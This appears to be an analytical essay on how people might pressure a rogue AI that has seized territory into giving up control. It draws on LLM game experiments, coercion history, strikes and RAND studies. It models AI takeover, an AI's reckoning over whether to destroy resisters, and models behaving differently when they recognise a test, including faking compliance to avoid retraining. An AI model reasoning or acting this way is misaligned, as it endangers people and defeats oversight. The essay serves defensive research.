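A newer experiment tested whether a record of failed work makes a model less likely to change direction. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a question answerable by following a trail through four documents. Before each model started, the researchers inserted a record of ten steps of earlier work into its history. In some trials the record followed a dead end, and in others an equally long record covered irrelevant documents. The model then had 12 chances to search or open a document.

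Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the irrelevant work. For seven of them, the drop was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched more than 80 per cent of the time. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 per cent of trials after the irrelevant work but only 23.5 per cent after the dead end.

In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the earlier work as either the model's own or someone else's, and this made no detectable difference. This suggests that the models were not defending their own decisions. They may have been more likely to continue whatever work filled their recent history. An AI whose records were full of plans for holding a territory might likewise be slow to consider leaving it. But most of these models did change direction, and a dead end in a document search is very different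 from a military campaign.

### A contest of endurance

The war of attrition is the game that most closely matches a struggle between an AI and people resisting it. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had two instances of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, play it against each other. The prize was worth 5 to each. Holding on reduced a player's payoff by 2 in the first round, and this penalty halved with each later round. If neither had surrendered by round 30, both lost.

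The games tended to end early, even before the researchers trained the models to play. But the untrained models sometimes surrendered at the same time, so both incurred costs and neither won. Training eliminated these double surrenders, and more games ended with only one side surrendering.

This shows that a model can give up a contest, but it is weak evidence that rising costs would make it do so. The cost of staying in this game fell over time and added up to less than 4 however long a player held on, so the winner always came out ahead. By the fourth round, staying cost only 0.25, so a player that had lasted that long had little reason to quit unless it expected its opponent to hold out until the end. Huh and Mohapatra also asked the players to aim for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own, and in one such equilibrium one side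 leaves immediately.

It is also unclear whether models quit sooner than people would. The war of attrition is a type of all-pay auction, a game in which losers pay as well as winners. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found no published study comparing models with people in such games.

### Why the results conflict

A single calculating actor could produce many of these results. In the investment task, the money had another good use and the executive could safely move it. In Payne's games, retreating gained nothing and could mean death. Under the stopping rule, too, the same losses can make an AI leave if it has a good exit and stay if it has none.

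However, the models' inconsistency is good reason to doubt that they were calculating like this. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. Some of this variation comes from the randomness that developers build into how models produce text. A model that was calculating might also alternate between options it rated almost equally, but it should not often give such different options almost equal ratings.

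The language of the prompt also affects what some models recommend, which is hard to reconcile with weighing costs and benefits. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and a strike would win with no risk of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended the strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English, even though the stakes and the odds were the same.

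A likelier explanation for much of the conflict is that models imitate what someone in their role would do. Business textbooks teach managers to ignore sunk costs, while Cold War histories describe many leaders who feared looking weak. Teo argues that in familiar games, models recall and recombine solutions from their training texts instead of working them out from the payoffs. Bose's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because gpt-oss-120B also ignored past spending on invented projects it could not have read about. The model could still have learned the general rule and applied it to new cases.

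If this is right, a future AI's behavior might depend on the role it saw itself in. Given the same costs and benefits, it might give up unprofitable regions if it saw itself as managing a portfolio, but hold on to every region if it saw itself as a besieged ruler.

A direct test would keep the role and the stakes the same, and vary only how much the model loses by staying and gains by leaving. Researchers could then see whether it leaves at about the point where staying becomes worse than leaving. None of these experiments did that, but Payne's game would need only a few changes. Payne could reduce each side's final score by the damage it suffered, let a side that withdrew keep something of value, and remove the leaders' profiles.

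Even that would test only how well a model pursues a goal someone else gave it, whereas a misaligned AI would have its own goals. It might calculate more carefully when something it valued was at stake, or it might value control for its own sake, which no prompt about a fictional president would reveal.

### Models that recognize a test

Models can sometimes tell when researchers are testing them, and may then behave differently. Bose cites earlier work in which reasoning models refused more requests when they thought they were being audited, and complied more often when they thought a situation was hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized a prompt as unreal.

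Models can behave differently in an experiment if they recognize it. Bose repeated a famous conformity study in which several participants secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths. gpt-oss-120B never gave the group's wrong answer when the prompt didn't mention the study, but did so 83.3 per cent of the time when Bose named it, often after stating the correct answer. Naming the study hardly changed the answers of two Llama models. gpt-oss-120B's answers about sunk costs were the same whether or not the experiment was named, so there is no sign that recognition produced that result.

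Presenting a decision as a game can also remove a model's reluctance. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch nuclear weapons, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model that believes no real city is at risk has little reason to back down, so Payne's games may make models look more stubborn than they would be in a real crisis.

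Recognising a test could also make an AI look more willing to give up control than it is. If a misaligned AI suspected that its developers were testing it, it would have a good reason to hand back a simulated power grid as soon as anyone asked, because they might retrain it if it refused. It would lose nothing by giving up a grid that didn't exist, so handing it back would be poor evidence of what the AI would do with a real one.

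## What resisters would have to impose

An AI that follows the stopping rule gives up control once resistance costs it more per period than its break-even cost. Resisters can do more damage, or they can lower the break-even cost by making victory less likely. In the main example, victory is worth 100 to the AI, an exit is worth 20 and the discount factor is 0.95. The break-even cost then simplifies to

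c* = 81h − 1,

where h is the chance that the resistance collapses in any one period. If h is 0.1, the AI stays unless it loses more than 7.1 a period. If resisters cut h to 0.02, so that they would last 50 periods on average instead of ten, it leaves once it loses more than about 0.6.

Resisters can therefore achieve more by surviving than by inflicting damage. Cutting h, the AI's chance of victory, by one percentage point has the same effect as adding 0.81 to the damage done each period. An AI losing 5 a period would leave if resisters did just over 40 per cent more damage, or if they cut h from 10 per cent to 7. If h fell below about 1.2 per cent, the AI would leave even if they did no damage, because victory would be too unlikely to be worth waiting for.

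Endurance looks especially powerful in this example because the AI gets nothing from the territory until it wins. If it collected a net tax of 6 a period, cutting h to 0.02 would lower the break-even cost only to 6.6, so resisters would also have to reduce what it collected. The AI also has a tolerable exit. If leaving were worth nothing to it, its break-even cost would be 100h, which stays above zero as long as it has any chance of winning.

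The AI also has to realise that the resistance will last. Suppose it loses 2 a period to resistance, and starts out thinking that h, the chance that the resistance ends in a given period, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.02. The AI finds 0.02 more likely with each period that the resistance survives, and gives up control after 16 periods.

### Punishment and denial

Strategists call doing more damage punishment, and making success less likely denial. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, compared the two using 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. He writes the value to a target of holding out against a demand as

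R = B p(B) − C p(C),

where B is what the target hopes to win or keep, p(B) is its chance of doing so, C is the harm it may suffer and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. The target gives in when R falls below zero. This resembles the stopping rule, with B in the place of victory and p(B) in the place of h, but it has no separate term for the exit value.

Pape divided the campaigns into 40 cases, because some targets' situations changed partway through. He rated the danger to the target's civilians and the target's military position. The position counts as weak here if the target couldn't be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory even with extra effort.

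| | Weak military position | Sound military position |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in great danger | 6 of 8 conceded | 2 of 8 conceded |
| Civilians in less danger | 8 of 9 conceded | 0 of 15 conceded |

Of the targets in a weak military position, 82 per cent conceded, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Danger to civilians mattered much less, with 50 per cent conceding when it was great and 33 per cent when it was not. Four of the cases involved nuclear coercion, which Pape thinks works differently because nuclear weapons can do more harm than any state could accept. Without those four, a third of targets conceded whether or not their civilians were in great danger, and none of the 21 in a sound military position did.

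The United States bombed North Vietnam heavily from 1965 to 1968 without getting the concessions it wanted. It bombed again in 1972, killing fewer civilians, and this time the North negotiated and halted its operations in the South for several years. Pape's *Hammer and Anvil* attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to stop, to a conventional invasion, which air power and South Vietnamese troops together could defeat.

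Critics have objected to most parts of this study. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, lists complaints about Pape's choice of cases, his division of outcomes into success and failure, and his use of different standards for punishment and denial. Mendes adds that what Pape calls successful coercion is just limited war. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, scholars often found the categories too mechanistic. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critical essay named after the book, argues that denial failed in the Second World War because surrender came only after decisive victories. Pape does count Germany in 1945 as a failure, but counts Japan's surrender as a success. He also rated each target's military position knowing how the dispute had ended, which may have made the pattern look neater than it was.

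Even if Pape is right about governments, punishment might work better against an AI. In his account, punishment harms civilians so that they will pressure their government to give in. A unitary AI would bear the losses itself, so nobody would have to pressure it. Punishment's failure against governments is therefore only weak evidence that destroying things an AI values would fail.

The same cases also suggest that endurance might achieve less than the stopping rule implies. Most of the targets that conceded were in danger of losing what they held or failing to take what they wanted. An AI that firmly controlled a power grid but had little chance of ending the resistance would be in a stronger position than those targets. Resisters might have to threaten the AI's control of the grid as well as outlast the AI.

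Two of the failed air campaigns Pape describes, the French one against the Algerian rebels and the Soviet one against the Afghans, give resisters some reason for hope. In both, guerrillas with no air force held out against an occupier that had one. Pape explains that guerrillas spread out their forces, need few supplies, and are hard for pilots to tell from everyone else. Movements with deep local support can also replace the leaders they lose. Al-Qaeda, which had little support in Pakistan, could not, and American strikes gradually wore it down. A dispersed local movement would therefore be more likely to keep h low than a small group loyal to a few leaders, though an AI with good enough surveillance could take away much of that advantage.

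Pape's findings suggest that an AI would be easier to coerce if it were running factories and data centres, because it would need a steady supply of electricity and parts in places people can find. A copy hidden on a disk, like a guerrilla, needs almost nothing. Pape also warns that coercion, even when it works, seldom saves much time or many resources compared with winning the war outright.

### Which losses would count

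A loss can make an AI give up control only if it sets back something the AI wants, and people might not know what that is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. The players, who included current and former officials, played senior members of the US government. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew. The agents did not communicate, and players said they needed a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI. Resisters who didn't know what an AI wanted could lose lives destroying things it didn't need.

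The loss also has to continue for as long as the AI keeps control. Because the AI ignores losses it has already suffered, a single destructive raid affects its decision only if the raid makes further raids seem more likely.

People must also be able to stop the damage when the AI leaves. In a passage that Mendes quotes, Schelling describes an ideal threat as one that nobody can call off but that ends automatically once the target complies. Even a little harassment that continues after the AI leaves can remove its incentive to leave. Suppose resistance costs the AI 8 a period, which is above its break-even cost of 7.1, but a few groups would keep doing 0.5 of damage a period forever after it left. That would take 10 off the exit value and raise the break-even cost to 8.55, so the AI would stay.

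Finally, destroying the resisters must leave the AI worse off than bearing the loss they cause. In the main example, the AI would do better to destroy them than to leave if it would lose less than 80 in total by destroying them. Doing more damage to the AI gives it no reason to spare the resisters, and could provoke the kind of mass killing that governments have used against guerrillas. Being useful to the AI does protect them. If control were worth only 30 without the resisters' work, and the AI lost 15 in destroying them, it would end up with 15, less than the 20 it could get by leaving.

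### Comparing the methods

| Method | Sets back the AI's goals | Continues | Stops when the AI leaves | Hard to end by killing the resisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General strike | If the AI needs human labour | While strikers can support themselves | Yes, people go back to work | Yes, unless machines can replace them |
| Refusal to maintain chips and power | Severely, until machines can do the work | Yes, and it grows as equipment wears out | Yes, though repairs take time | Yes, if few others have the skills |
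| Sabotage | If it hits scarce equipment | Only if raids outpace repairs | If every group obeys orders to stop | No |
| Armed resistance | If it threatens the AI's hold | Often for years | Least certain, since some groups may fight on | No |

Refusing to work comes closest to Schelling's ideal. Workers can end a strike just by returning to work, and an occupier can't replace their labour by killing them. The main weakness is that strikers lose their own livelihoods.

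In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region to collect overdue reparations, much of them in coal. Miners, railway workers and officials refused to cooperate, and the German government supported them by printing money, which fed ruinous inflation. The occupiers brought in their own railway staff. Germany called off the campaign in September, and the troops stayed until 1925, by which time a new reparations agreement was in force. Pape lists the occupation among the famous failures of coercion, so France didn't get its way easily. But the strikers couldn't hold out long enough to drive the troops away, and an AI with capable robots could replace strikers more easily than France replaced the railway workers.

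Refusing to maintain chips and power stations would be a more targeted strike. If a fifth of an AI's remaining chips failed every year and nobody made new ones, it would have 80 per cent after one year and about a third after five. Cutting off fuel for power stations would take effect much sooner. An AI that expected either might stockpile parts or fuel before it seized control, and people would then need to hold out longer than its stocks lasted.

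Saboteurs have to keep up with repairs. Suppose each site produces 4 units of value a period for the AI, and saboteurs need to reduce its output by 8 units a period. Two sites must then be out of action at all times. If a repair takes two periods, one successful raid per period is enough. If the AI learns to repair a site in half a period, they need four. Saboteurs can keep each site out of action for longer by hitting equipment that takes months to replace, but people may need the same equipment once the AI has gone.

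Armed resistance could directly threaten the AI's hold on territory, which no strike can do. It also gives the AI the strongest reason to kill people. It may be difficult to end, because armed movements often split and a leader who promises the AI peace may not speak for every group. Strikers need much less discipline to keep a promise to stop, because most want to return to work anyway.

### When soldiers can't change sides

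Many civil resistance movements have won without doing their opponents much material harm, because the people who enforced the ruler's orders stopped obeying. In the Philippines in February 1986, the defence minister and a senior general turned against Ferdinand Marcos after a disputed election. Huge crowds protected them, and soldiers refused to attack the crowds. Marcos still wanted to stay in power, but too few people would fight for him, and within days he had left for Hawaii.

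A unitary AI wouldn't face this danger if its machines did the enforcing. Its drones would have no relatives among the protesters and no careers to protect under the next government, and other copies of the AI would share its goals, so larger protests wouldn't make a mutiny more likely. Peaceful resistance might still make a massacre less likely, but it would lose one of its main ways of winning.

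An AI that had recently seized control might still depend on human police, managers and technicians, and resisters could win them over as Filipinos won over soldiers. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to replace these helpers first. After that, civil resistance could work only by withholding labour or goods the AI needed. If the AI needed nothing from a country, the people there would have no influence of this kind, even if they were united against it.

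### Chokepoints and free-riding

Workers an AI needs may still have no leverage, because the AI might be able to get the same work from someone else. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Suppose repairs are worth 10 a period to the AI, and two crews can each do them all. If each crew would accept 1 rather than go without work, they will undercut each other until the price is close to 1. A coalition of both crews could ask for almost 10, or refuse to do the repairs at any price.

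Coalitions like this are much easier to hold together if their members have different skills. Suppose any one of ten crews could keep a power station running, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. The station shuts down only if all ten refuse, and the chance of that is 35 per cent. If the station needs all ten crews because each does something the others can't, a single refusal shuts it down. Even if each crew has only a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent.

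Wider resistance has a free-rider problem because everyone would benefit if the AI left, whether or not they had helped. Suppose 1,000 people live under the AI, and its departure is worth 100 to each of them. Each person who resists loses 5 and raises the chance that the AI leaves by a tenth of a percentage point. Resisting therefore gains that person only 0.1 on average, so a purely self-interested person would leave it to others. But if all 1,000 resisted, the AI would leave, and each person would gain 100 and lose only 5.

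Human movements often overcome this problem through loyalty, strike funds and social pressure on people who stop resisting. These are harder to organise if the opponent can read everyone's messages. In one of the RAND exercises, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so people would need a secure way to communicate. An AI could also reward informers individually, while the benefits of resisting would be spread across everyone.

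A chokepoint reduces the free-rider problem because each member of a small, indispensable group knows that their refusal matters. But Mohseni warns that this gives leverage to that group, not to people in general. If chip engineers could reduce the AI's payoff by 10 units a period by refusing to work, it could offer them 9 units a period to continue and still be better off. To make it withdraw, the engineers would have to turn down this very good offer for everyone else's sake. Mohseni makes the same point about proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Whether everyone else benefits depends on how the people who control the chokepoint treat them.

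Any chokepoint might also be temporary. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. He recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. Resisters could use those figures to estimate how long a refusal to work would remain effective.

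### Measures that would hurt everyone

People might instead try to attack a rogue AI everywhere at once. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three measures that the United States could in principle take quickly and alone. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. The second is to shut down the internet worldwide. The third is to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or try to remove it from infected machines.

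Vermeer finds that none of these is likely to be reliable. Nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do to well-shielded computers, but they could cripple power grids, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. The internet has so many independent routes that a complete shutdown may be impossible. A partial shutdown would disrupt vital services and at best contain the AI. The specialised programs are still speculative and might themselves escape human control. Vermeer concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that the lack of good remedies makes prevention more important.

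The paper deliberately leaves out ways to deter, coerce or persuade an AI, though it describes them as likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. A measure that couldn't destroy an AI might still make control not worth keeping, so these findings don't settle whether people could induce one to withdraw. Electromagnetic pulses would be a poor way to do so because the damage, once done, would be the same whether the AI stayed or left, and only the threat of more pulses could influence its decision. An internet shutdown would suit this purpose better because people could restore the connections when the AI withdrew. But it would work only if the AI lost a lot from the disruption, and a capable AI might find other ways to communicate.

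Vermeer also argues that the pulses would make sense only if they harmed the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than they harmed humanity's efforts to survive. An AI with shielded robots and backups might recover first, leaving people without the computers and electricity they needed to resist it. Similar reasoning applies to smaller campaigns, since cutting the power to a data centre could also cut it to a hospital, and the AI might have batteries.

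Many players in the RAND exercises thought the government's current capabilities were inadequate and an effective response to a rogue AI that had spread widely might be nearly impossible. The exercises recorded expert opinion and didn't test how an AI would respond to pressure. Still, much of what the players asked for would help people endure. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care in case the existing ones couldn't be recovered. A population that could feed itself without the AI's systems would be harder to starve into submission, which would lower h directly.

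Preparations like these could also help if the AI was not acting alone. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also work against a rogue state or a company that used one to seize power.

Some players thought the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy machines that the AI could use. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis, and could escalate the damage. Uncoordinated attacks would also make it harder to promise the AI that the attacks would stop if it withdrew.

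The choice between damage and endurance depends partly on how much people harm themselves by resisting. Suppose they lose 3 for every 1 they take from the AI. In the earlier example, the AI was unsure whether the resistance would last, and losses of 2 a period made it leave after 16 periods, by which time people would have lost 96. If they could take 4 a period from the AI, it would leave as soon as it saw that they could keep this up, perhaps after a single period in which they lost 12. Endurance needs less strength, but people can lose far more in total, so they would do better to rely on it only if they could not do enough damage quickly.
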